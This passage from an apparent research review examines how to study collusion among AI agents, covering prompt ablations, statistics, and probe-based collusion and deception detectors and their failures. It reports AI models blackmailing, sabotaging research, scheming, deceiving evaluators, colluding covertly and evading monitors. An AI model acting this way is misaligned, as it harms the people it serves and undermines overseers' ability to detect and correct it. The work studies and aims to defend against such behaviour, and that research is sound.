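The effect was larger on the invented content than on the textbook problem. If the model had been repeating a memorised result, the opposite should have happened, because the result comes from the textbook problem and the model had probably never seen the invented content. This suggests that the model had learned an abstract script, something like "in a framing experiment, people play safe with gains and gamble with losses", and could apply it to new material. Bose suggests that the textbook version may even weaken the script's effect, because the model has also memorised a specific answer to it.

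If models have a similar script for conspiracies, then renaming the companies or moving a cartel to another planet would not remove its influence. The researcher would have to disguise the plot itself. But the evidence for an abstract script is limited. Bose used only one fixed set of material for each type of content, so the larger effect may be specific to the invented set. The model might also have been producing the behavior expected of a test subject, which would result in the same pattern.

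The story hypothesis has trouble explaining the blind condition. The disease problem is one of the best-known problems in psychology, yet it produced almost no effect when the experiment wasn't named. If a familiar plot were enough, the textbook version should have produced the effect without the name. The model may not have recognised the problem, or it may have recognised it but performed the effect only when the prompt made clear that this was the point. Collusion scenarios rarely name the experiment, so this affects how much the result can explain about them.

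The other experiments make a single script-based explanation less likely:

- In the named conformity experiment, invented symbols cut gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 83.3% to 39.2%. Here the familiar content does seem to have mattered.
- People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, an effect of about 0.35. The model's effect never exceeded 0.02 in size, even when the prompt named the experiment. The model has surely read about this effect as well, so a known script and a label are not always enough.
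- An arbitrary number usually pulls people's estimates towards it. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and almost repeated it when the quantity was invented, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Repeating it may have been sensible, as it was the only information available.
- In an experiment on favouring one's own group, the model often refused to take part. Without a persona, it refused 23.8% of the time in the named textbook version, compared with 2.5% for the agreeable persona and 1.9% for the disagreeable one.

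The personas had large effects elsewhere too. The disagreeable one was a single sentence describing the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. In the named condition, it changed the framing effect from 0.619 to −0.319 on the textbook problem and from 0.787 to −0.456 on the invented ones, so the model now preferred to gamble with gains. It also eliminated conformity in all three models. The story hypothesis predicts that changing the character will change the behaviour. But "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform, so Bose treats the personas as instructions. A collusion prompt that describes an agent as cunning or loyal to its partner has the same problem.

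### Characters who know what only the author knows

A model could continue a story as an actor, limited to what its character knows, or as an author who can see the whole scene. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested which of the two models more closely resemble. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing, in Spanish, a mirror in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows.

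Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different object and place. A model that is only guessing should name the twin's details as often as the real ones, so Zhang subtracts the rate for the twin's details from the rate for the real ones. Characters played by 11 open models used details from speech in a language the characters didn't know 66.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was 72.2 points for speech they couldn't hear and, in a second set of scenes, 72.0 points for private messages they couldn't read.

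Most of the models understood the scene. When Zhang asked them directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of cases. Even in the scenes where a model answered correctly, the leak was 68.4 points. The leak was nearly as large when the models were told to write the character's line as the scene's author (76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech) as when they played the character (82 and 87). Zhang suggests that the leak comes from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things a character failed to notice.

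Zhang did not study collusion, but the result suggests a possible error in collusion experiments. If an agent's prompt describes its partner's private plan, the agent may act on that plan even though its character could not know it. The two agents would then appear coordinated without exchanging any signals. In Zhang's tests, hidden information affected characters' choices as well as their speech. When characters in four of the models chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact changed how often they picked a given place by 49 to 63 percentage points. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each agent only information it could have observed, which eliminated the leak in Zhang's tests.

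Newer proprietary models mostly kept to what the character knew. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point above guessing in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene only listed the character's languages, but 3 points with more reasoning effort. Good behaviour could depend on formatting, however. Leakage of unheard speech by Gemma-4-31B, an open model, rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

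### Training text about misbehaving AI

If models learn these stories from their training text, changing the text should change their behaviour. The idea that writing about misbehaving AI makes AI misbehave is called self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of it. The study compared four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed in the text about AI in their training data. Each version answered thousands of questions by choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to its own values while hiding this from evaluators.

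The ordinary version of the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a version trained on very little text about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, equal to about 1% of the training text, raised the rate to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

Most of this supports the hypothesis, but the increase from 45% to 51% is weak evidence. It appeared only on questions that had matching training documents. On the other questions, the ordinary model and the one trained on extra text about misbehaviour both scored 40%, while the one trained on extra text about good behaviour scored 6%. After Tice and colleagues trained the models further as assistants, the model given extra text about misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. However, adding such text only late in the initial training could leave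 a lasting increase. The documents also included research papers and news articles, so the effects are not specific to fiction.

Anthropic has applied the same idea to larger models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues revisited the company's blackmail study in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of "a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, because its safety training included very little tool use. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Strategic reasoning doesn't obviously explain this, since the name doesn't change the goal or the payoffs.

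Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories about AIs behaving well, and misbehaviour in these tests fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This training taught the model principles and reasons as well as a different kind of character, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories.

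Stories about human characters can also affect a model's behavior. In another experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When the training stories contained no sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Ordinary fiction about human conspirators might therefore affect AI agents too, but none of these training experiments measured whether agents colluded.

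### When the story has real consequences

The main objection to the story hypothesis, which Shanahan and colleagues raised themselves, is that it may explain the behaviour without making it any safer. If an agent can send email or use a bank account, someone it tricks into sending money loses that money whether or not the agent was playing a role. Many models now have such tools. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Similarly, if two pricing agents fix prices, their customers pay more even if the agents are imitating stories about cartels.

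This objection is right about harm, but the explanation still affects when to expect collusion and how to prevent it. A strategic agent should stop colluding if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. An agent continuing a story might keep colluding, since fictional criminals often ignore the risk, but a different role or a less dramatic prompt might stop it. An operator can't rely on the prompt alone, however, because the agent also reads emails, documents and messages from other agents, any of which could introduce a similar story.

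## Prompt ablation: changing one cue at a time

The most direct test of whether a cue matters is an ablation, in which researchers remove the cue and run the experiment again. They keep the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt fixed, change one element, and compare how often the agents collude in each version. The comparison provides the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from many studies of scheming.

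The researcher assigns each episode to a version of the prompt, so the two sets of episodes differ only in the edit and by chance. If the collusion rates differ by more than chance would produce, the edit caused the difference. This method works better with language models than with people because a researcher can restart a model from any saved point, and it will have no memory of the other version. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) took 15 saved histories of paired GPT-6-Luna agents, told the agents that their reward had stopped, and continued each history with and without the prompt's instruction to maximise reward. The remaining collusion did not appear to depend on that instruction, but 15 histories are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the paper describes the test as exploratory.

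Zeng and Rudzicz found that a similar edit had a large effect. When they removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and scoring, GPT-4.1's acceptance of a secret strategic hint fell from 100% to 14%, while its acceptance of a secret communication channel stayed at 100%. One ablation is therefore weak evidence of how other models would respond, or even of how the same model would respond to a different tool.

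### What else the edit changes

A researcher who edits a prompt's words usually wants to draw a conclusion about what those words express, but the edit may change other things too.

Changing a cue may also change the payoffs. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had the open model Gemma 3 12B play a Deutsche Bank silver trader in a simulation based on a real price-fixing lawsuit. Another bank, UBS, asked it six times per episode to help move the price. The agent traded in the requested direction after 5% of neutral requests, 25% of requests that stressed losses, and 33% of those that also made the agent responsible. Margolin also varied memos from the agent's own management, which reported a $4 million loss and threatened to close the desk, or reported a profit and promised expansion. As Margolin points out, these memos changed the stated outcomes as well as the wording, so they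 can't isolate the effect of framing. UBS's requests may have the same problem, since "we're both underwater" is a claim about money.

The edit may also change what the model assumes about facts the prompt doesn't mention. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher figures for both the price it had paid last time and the price of a competing product. An experimenter's choice of price can't change what a real shopper paid in the past. As prices increased, the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, whereas about 1,000 human respondents simply bought less.

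An agent that reads "secret channel" may assume a weaker monitor or a partner who has already agreed to something. To check this, researchers could show each version of the prompt to fresh copies of the model and use a fill-in-the-blank question to get their estimate of the chance that anyone else sees the channel. If the estimates differed between versions, the edit would have changed the model's understanding of the situation. Stating in both versions whether anyone else sees the channel would help, but it would also draw attention to that fact. Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model about the experimental design. That may work for simulated shoppers, but in a collusion study it would reveal the hypothesis to the agents.

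Models also respond to edits that change nothing of substance. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They recommend comparing each edit with a placebo, a paraphrase that changes about the same proportion of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method still detected gender bias in a task about people's occupations, so it doesn't remove every effect. In a collusion experiment, "blue channel" might serve as a placebo for "secret channel".

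A researcher who tests one sentence containing "secret" and reports the result as the effect of secrecy is also assuming that other wordings would have the same effect. Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a statistical model that treats the wordings as a sample from a larger set. Wording can also affect scoring. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rephrasing the instructions to a model that grades other models can reverse how it ranks them, which is a concern for any study that uses a model to rate messages for collusion.

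### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher runs 100 episodes in each of four conditions, varying whether two agents talk in a shared or a private channel and whether the prompt calls their conversation "secret".

| Channel | Plain wording | "Secret" used | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Private | 30% | 52% | 22 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 22 − 4 = 18 percentage points. Each rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, and the variances of the four independent cells add up:

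0.000475 + 0.000819 + 0.002100 + 0.002496 = 0.00589.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.077, or 7.7 points. The 95% interval is therefore 18 ± 1.96 × 7.7, or about 3 to 33 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the shared-channel cells contain only 5 and 9 cases of collusion. A method based on Wilson intervals, which are more reliable at low rates, gives about 2 to 33 points, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

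With these prompts, the word raised collusion in the private channel, and by more points than in the shared one. A researcher who had tested it only in the shared channel might have dismissed it. The word may still have an effect in the shared channel, because the interval for the 4-point difference there runs from about −3 to 11. Agents with a private channel and plain wording still colluded 30% of the time, so the word was not necessary for collusion.

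The interaction also depends on the scale. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. In the example, the word multiplies the odds of collusion by 1.9 in the shared channel and 2.5 in the private one. The ratio of these is about 1.3, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 4.8, so there is no good evidence on the odds scale that the word's effect differs between the channels. The 18 percentage points would still matter to an operator who wants to know how many extra episodes of collusion to expect.

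We can't tell from either scale why the word matters. In a private channel, the agents may take "secret" to mean that nobody else is reading their messages, but in a shared channel the setup contradicts this. The researcher could check this explanation by stating in all four prompts exactly who can read the messages.

These calculations count each episode once. Suppose that each episode has ten turns and the researcher scores all 1,000 turns per cell, with the same rates. If the researcher treated the turns as independent, the interval would shrink to about 13 to 23. But agents that agree on a plan in turn two will probably still be following it in turn nine. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by

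1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of turns per episode and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the interval is about 7 to 29. If *ρ* is 1, the extra turns add no information and the interval returns to 3 to 33. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, make a similar adjustment from the data.

This error is easy to miss because the estimate stays at 18 points and only the interval changes, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains. In one of that study's tests, 5,200 scored answers came from just eight distinct prompts. Margolin avoided the error by treating each episode as the unit, so the 60 requests in each condition counted as ten episodes. The resulting estimate of the interaction between loss and responsibility was imprecise. It was 0.0 points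 with a standard error of 9.4, so even an interaction as large as the one in the invented example would fall just inside the interval.

More episodes with the same four prompts would make the estimate more precise for those prompts only. To learn about the word more generally, the researcher could write ten matched sets of the four prompts, each phrased differently, and run ten episodes per prompt, keeping the total at 400. If the true interaction varied between sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for the average interaction would be roughly 0 to 36. With only one set, the same variation would give an interval of about −15 to 51. The original interval of 3 to 33 is narrower because it ignores this variation. The ten sets would also show whether the effect ever changes direction.

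### Leaving the keywords out

A researcher can also try to leave cues out from the start instead of removing them from a finished scenario. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied whether competing agents would come to cooperate on their own. They avoided instructive phrases such as "you may cooperate" and keywords such as "price war" that might reveal what the simulation was about.

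In Wu and colleagues' pricing game, two GPT-4 agents ran rival firms and tried to maximise profit. The competitive price was 6 and the full cartel price was 8. They ran each setting five times. In the run they present without communication, prices settled at around 7 by round 400. When the firms could talk about anything, they began making price agreements within 30 rounds, and prices ended up near 8.

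Wu and colleagues tested their choice of wording by adding explicit instructions to cooperate. In a number-guessing game where everyone who tied for first place won a dollar, 24 agents chose more similar numbers the more rounds of discussion they had. When the prompt said they must cooperate, they all chose the same number after one round. Encouraging cooperation in the pricing game also made agreement faster and steadier. Wu and colleagues conclude that cooperation was spontaneous in the original versions, which lacked these instructions.

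The comparison shows that the original agents weren't acting as if they had orders to cooperate. But an order is much stronger than a keyword, and none of these tests restores only "price war" to the prompt, so the effect of omitting it remains unknown. Wu and colleagues also argue that models relying on prior knowledge of cartels would have fixed prices immediately, rather than over about 200 rounds. That counts against simple recall, but a model imitating fiction could also collude gradually, because fictional conspirators take time to trust each other. The scenario still prompts two rivals to chat in every round, which is itself a cue.

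### Dividing the credit among cues

In the invented example, adding both the private channel and the word raises collusion by 47 points, from 5% to 52%. The word accounts for 4 of those points if the researcher adds it before the channel, and 22 if the researcher adds it afterwards. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced total, averages over every possible order. It gives the word (4 + 22)/2 = 13 points and the channel (43 + 25)/2 = 34 points, which add up to 47. For element *i* of *n*, the formula is

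*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers all *n*! orders, *S* is the set of elements added before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the change those elements produce together.

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) used this rule to audit simulated consumer choices. One question offers a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi made ten edits that left the offer unchanged, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", and one that changed a price by $150. Testing every combination took 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts. For two of the four models, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 versions of the question.

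A second audit divides credit for a model's answer among the individual words of the prompt, replacing removed words with blanks. For one model, Muse Glimmer, the prices and travel times received only 11.2% of the credit. The letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B had the most influence.

Mohammadi also tested a deliberate cue by changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200". In the original wording, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. But across all 1,024 combinations of the ten harmless edits, the cue raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. Adding four invisible characters after the original question produced the same increase as adding "only". A researcher who tested "only" just in the original wording would have concluded that it was persuasive, but comparing it with a placebo edit like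 the invisible characters would have cast doubt on that conclusion.

Mohammadi could read the probability of a one-letter answer directly from the model, but a collusion study would have to estimate the rate of collusion from many complete episodes. At 100 episodes per prompt, the full audit of 2,048 prompts would require more than 200,000 episodes. Auditing only the role, goal, channel label and monitor would require 16 prompts and 1,600 episodes.

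A Shapley value can be near zero because an element never matters or because its effects in different contexts cancel out. Mohammadi therefore also reports each element's effect when added alone and when removed from the complete prompt. In the invented example, these effects are 4 and 22 points for the word "secret", which is more informative than the average of 13.

### Asking a fresh model what the experiment expects

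An ablation can show that a cue changed the agents' behaviour without showing whether they guessed the purpose of the experiment. To find out whether they did, a researcher can adapt the pre-experimental inquiry, which *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) also calls a "non-experiment". Asking a model to respond as if it were the subject would be almost the same as running the experiment, so the adapted version should ask about the experimenter.

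The researcher shows a fresh copy of the model the full prompt for one cell, as quoted text, and asks what the experiment is testing. This first question should be open-ended, because mentioning collusion would give away the answer. The researcher then asks what result the experimenter expects and how often the agents will collude. After repeating this with many copies for each cell, the researcher compares the guesses with what the subjects did.

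If the copies guessed 10%, 15%, 35% and 60% for the four cells in the invented example, that would show that the model can work out the expected pattern from the prompts, but not that the agents did so during the task or colluded because of it. The copies could also have reached these figures by thinking about incentives, since anyone who understands what a private channel allows might expect more collusion when agents have one.

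Disagreement is more informative. If the copies expect "secret" to make no difference but it adds 22 points, an expectation they can report doesn't explain the effect. Orne thought experimenters could be fairly comfortable only with results that people in a non-experiment failed to predict. A model's failure to predict a result is less reassuring. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that what models say about their own behaviour is generic. Some flatly deny misbehaviour, even when asked about a third party, so a copy might guess 0% in every cell. To check for this, the researcher could include a prompt with an obvious purpose and discard the guesses of any model that fails to identify that purpose.

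The agents' expectations may also change during an episode. Orne suggested stopping different groups of participants at different points to question them, because the questions could affect anyone who then continued. With a model, the researcher can copy the transcript at several turns and question the model on each copy without affecting the original episode.

To test whether an expectation causes a behaviour, the researcher has to change the expectation. Orne and Gustafson did this in a lie-detector study. They told one group that only psychopaths and habitual liars could fool the machine, and another that highly intelligent, mature people could. After the first trial, they told a random half of each group that the machine had caught them and the other half that it hadn't. On the next trial, people who had got the result they wanted were harder to detect, whether they had wanted to be caught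 or to fool the machine.

A collusion study could keep the scenario the same and vary one sentence about how capable agents have behaved in similar situations. If changing that sentence changed the amount of collusion, a plausible cause would be what the agents think is expected of them. The sentence would have to describe agents unlike the partner, because otherwise it would also give each agent information about its partner's likely behavior.

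## Being told to collude and deciding to collude

In many collusion experiments, the prompt explicitly tells the agents to collude, and sometimes also why and how. These experiments can show what agents can do together, or whether a monitor would notice, but they are much weaker evidence about what the same agents would do if nobody asked them to collude.

### Capability and propensity

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model's capabilities as the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model can have a capability without the matching propensity, as when it could explain how to build a weapon but declines to. In a 2025 example from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could sometimes underperform on purpose in a test when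 prompted to, but the institute had no evidence then of models attempting it spontaneously.

A measured rate of collusion combines the two:

rate = P(agents try) × P(they succeed | they try).

In the committee experiment by Mohsin and Rahman, collusion succeeded in 412 of 1,000 episodes. An automatic audit found that in about 15% of episodes the briefed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. They therefore attempted collusion in about 846 episodes and succeeded in 49% of those. An instruction to collude is meant to make agents try in nearly every episode, so that the overall success rate mainly measures ability. Without an instruction, a low rate is ambiguous, because the agents may not have tried or may have tried and failed.

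### Instruction, goal and method

A role prompt can supply any of three things: an instruction to collude, a goal that collusion would serve, and a method for colluding. In one committee episode about insecure voting software, the brief gave the agents the goal of relieving pressure from a governor's office and avoiding $12 million in possible liability for the vendor. It also instructed them to steer the vote unnoticed. The invitation to the private channel left the method to the agents.

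In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the goal and the hints about method separately, though they tested single agents with no one to collude with. They built 400 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools to complete a harmless task, and scored whether it secretly pursued something else. With neither a long-term goal nor any hints in the prompt, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding a long-term goal raised this to between 74% and 81%. Detailed hints about method had a large effect on some models and little on others. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised the rate from 71% to 98% for OpenAI's o1, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

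Here too, a stated goal can act as an instruction. In one scenario, the stated goal was to gain lasting access to a bank's systems and make the bank dependent on the agent.

The rates are also probably too high, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during development. They used a model to judge the runs, and on a sample labelled by people they report that it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. This combination is possible only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognise an honest run, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

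Models that rarely collude without guidance may lack a method rather than the willingness. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), colluding agents first had to identify each other. Two of the three model families never succeeded without guidance on how to find a partner, but all three succeeded at least sometimes with it.

But models sometimes scheme without being instructed to. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had one model deal with another in two games, with and without an instruction to scheme. In one game, the prompt told a model that it was misaligned and gave it a choice between confessing to an evaluator and deceiving it. All four models chose deception every time, even without the instruction. In the other, a model acting as a restaurant consultant could earn a 20% commission by recommending the restaurant its client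 would like less. Without an instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 85% of trials when the client trusted it fully and both could see their past consultations, but the rate varied widely between models and versions of the game. Both games supplied payoffs, and the first also told the model it was misaligned, so removing the instruction left much of the role prompt in place.

### What instructed collusion can show

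Telling agents to collude is a reasonable way to test whether they can. If they fail when given a motive, a private channel and an explicit request, they will probably also fail with less help, although a better prompt might still get them to collude.

Instructing models to collude is also a reasonable way to start testing a detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that evaluating a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they currently lack good ones. An instruction seems to provide the label, but that label may describe what the prompt asked for more accurately than it describes the model.

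Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a deceptive character is trying to create false beliefs. In one benchmark scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent with a security breach to hide from the president. It lied, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, claimed that a correct answer would help them do harm, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that wanted to fool the user would not have revealed.

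Detectors trained on instructed deception may also miss uninstructed deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied this with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Luikham trained some probes on cases where Llama 3.1 70B had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and these reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on the uninstructed cases. A version that also had to distinguish fabrication from omission identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications.

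The gap was larger in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), where a lie detector distinguished truthful answers almost perfectly from instructed deception but barely from spontaneous deception. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers were spontaneous, so a single overall score could easily have hidden the failure.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing collusion detectors. In its main part, four agents form a committee, and in half the runs the researchers tell some of them to collude. Probe-based detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00 in this part for all four models tested. The researchers then tried five detectors on pairs of agents that approved each other's work without being able to check it properly, although nobody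 had told them to collude. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, and three of the five detectors were no better than guessing. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded or had simply shown poor judgement.

### Agents that receive the brief and refuse

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that collusion probes had learned to detect the instruction to collude. In the published tests, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly without responding to anything the agents decided. An early version of their own benchmark had the same flaw. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but scored failed attempts as highly as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" that had no partners.

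They therefore added agents that receive the brief and refuse it. In 300 committee episodes, some members got the colluders' brief and private invitation word for word, plus a note telling them that they had thought about it and decided not to go along. These members refused in 681 of their 706 private replies. All the briefed members voted for the target in 4% of these episodes, compared with 41% without the note.

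That drop is informative about behaviour as well as about probes. With the same model, motive, target and channel, a note reversing the instruction removed nearly all of the collusion. But both the colluders and the refusers mostly did what their prompts told them, rather than deciding for themselves whether to collude.

To check that the results weren't specific to committees, Mohsin and Rahman wrote a second task in which a board reviews a software change. In each of the 36 scenarios, the change contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. The fair option is to request changes, and the colluders aim to get the code approved as it is. Of 1,476 episodes, 504 were collusion attempts, and 316 of those (63%) succeeded. The brief in this task included a plausible cover story as well as a motive, so it supplied part of the method. That might help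 explain why collusion succeeded more often than in the committee task, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The researchers wrote each instruction in five wordings and tested every probe on scenarios and wordings absent from its training. They also scored the episodes before the vote. After the vote, a rule that only checks for votes for the target reaches 0.990 without examining the model.

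Under these conditions, the published probe scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. A second published detector, AcMAS, did little better. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it because its code wasn't available, and their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly.

They then trained their own probe, including the refusers among the examples of innocent behaviour. It separated colluders from refusers with a perfect score of 1.00. But when they deleted the brief and the private messages and reran the model on the agents' public messages alone, the score fell to 0.61. In the same test, near-perfect scores fell to 0.75 on code review and, on the committee task with two larger models, to 0.77 (Qwen3-32B) and 0.80 (Mistral-Small-24B). So the brief accounts for most of the separation, though somewhat less of it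 in these three cases.

The probe also responded to the brief when agents did not act on it. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, it flagged 59% of the episodes in which colluders neither made a deal nor voted for the target. It flagged 90% of the episodes in which colluders acted, and 5% of the episodes with refusers.

### What each comparison can identify

Mohsin and Rahman explain these results with a simple model of what a probe measures. They write the internal activity *h* as

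*h* = *φ*(context, *X*; *W*),

where the context is the text in front of the model, *X* is what the agent writes and *W* is the model's weights. A probe trained to separate two groups may use any difference between them. Its score identifies a cause only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. The researchers list their comparisons on this basis:

| Comparison | What differs | What a high score could reflect |
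|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, full text | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, brief and private messages deleted | The agents' own messages | Traces in what they wrote |
| Colluders that acted and colluders that didn't | Decision | The decision |
| Free choosers that joined and free choosers that refused | Decision | The decision |
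| Agents with a collusive goal trained in and agents with honest training, no brief | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training |
| Any episodes scored after the vote | The outcome | The outcome |

Two rows differ only in the decision, but the researchers inferred it from behaviour and could not assign it at random. For example, colluders that acted may have had more persuasive partners than those that didn't. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

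### Agents that choose for themselves

In another 900 committee episodes, the selected agents received the collusion brief, the private invitation, and a sentence saying that whether to go along was entirely their own decision. Of 2,362 such agents, 560 refused and 1,802 showed at least one sign of joining, by agreeing in private or voting for the target. Only 674 did both. The share that joined is therefore 76% if either sign is enough and 29% if both are required.

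These figures come closer to measuring a propensity to collude than the 41% from the instructed episodes, but the private invitation still told agents to agree on how they would steer the committee without being noticed. A model trained to follow instructions might treat that as the real request and the sentence about choice as politeness. The episodes also can't show how often agents would come up with such a scheme themselves, because the brief had already proposed it.

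Because all the free choosers had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused can't rely on the instruction. This probe, which Mohsin and Rahman call the decision probe, scored 0.98 on free choosers in new scenarios and 0.93 on the instructed colluders and refusers. After they deleted the brief, it still scored 0.73 on the instructed agents, compared with 0.61 for their earlier probe. This suggests that an agent's decision leaves some trace in the model's internal activity that is separate from the instruction's.

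The evidence for that trace depends on how the researchers define joining. The figures above come from a probe trained on agents that agreed in private and voted for the target. When the researchers defined joining by votes alone, the scores for instructed colluders and refusers fell to 0.81 with the brief and 0.62 without it, leaving almost no advantage over the earlier probe. The decision probe was also a weak monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts on the committee, and it was most often wrong about agents that were coordinating honestly. It may be detecting private agreement more than intention to deceive.

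### A goal trained into the weights

A researcher can also give an agent a goal without putting it in the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained two small sets of additional weights for Qwen3-14B, one on replies from agents that had followed a brief to collude, with the brief deleted, and the other on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. They then ran ten new scenarios in which every agent had the same honest prompt and the selected members also received a neutral invitation to a private channel.

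In a pilot, members with the collusive weights voted for the target 96% of the time. Members with the honest weights or the original model never did. In the main run, with about 100 episodes per condition, the probe trained on instructed colluders separated members with the collusive weights from those with the honest weights at 0.995. The decision probe scored 0.928. The probes can't have been detecting an instruction, because there wasn't one. They also scored 0.991 and 0.891 on messages written before any of the selected members had publicly argued for the target, so they weren't just detecting open advocacy.

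The result is less clear about whether the probe would work as a monitor. With its threshold set on the earlier data, the probe trained on instructed colluders flagged every episode with the collusive weights, but also 21% of episodes with the honest weights and 28% of episodes with the original model.

These agents colluded without an instruction because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the replies of instructed colluders, so their behavior isn't evidence that the model has a propensity to collude. The probes might also have responded to the style of those replies, since the honest weights control for extra training in general but not for style. And because no brief supplied a motive, the agents could have learned only something like "work with partners to push the option that the evidence doesn't support". Mohsin and Rahman consider this closer to coordinated sabotage than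 to collusion for gain.

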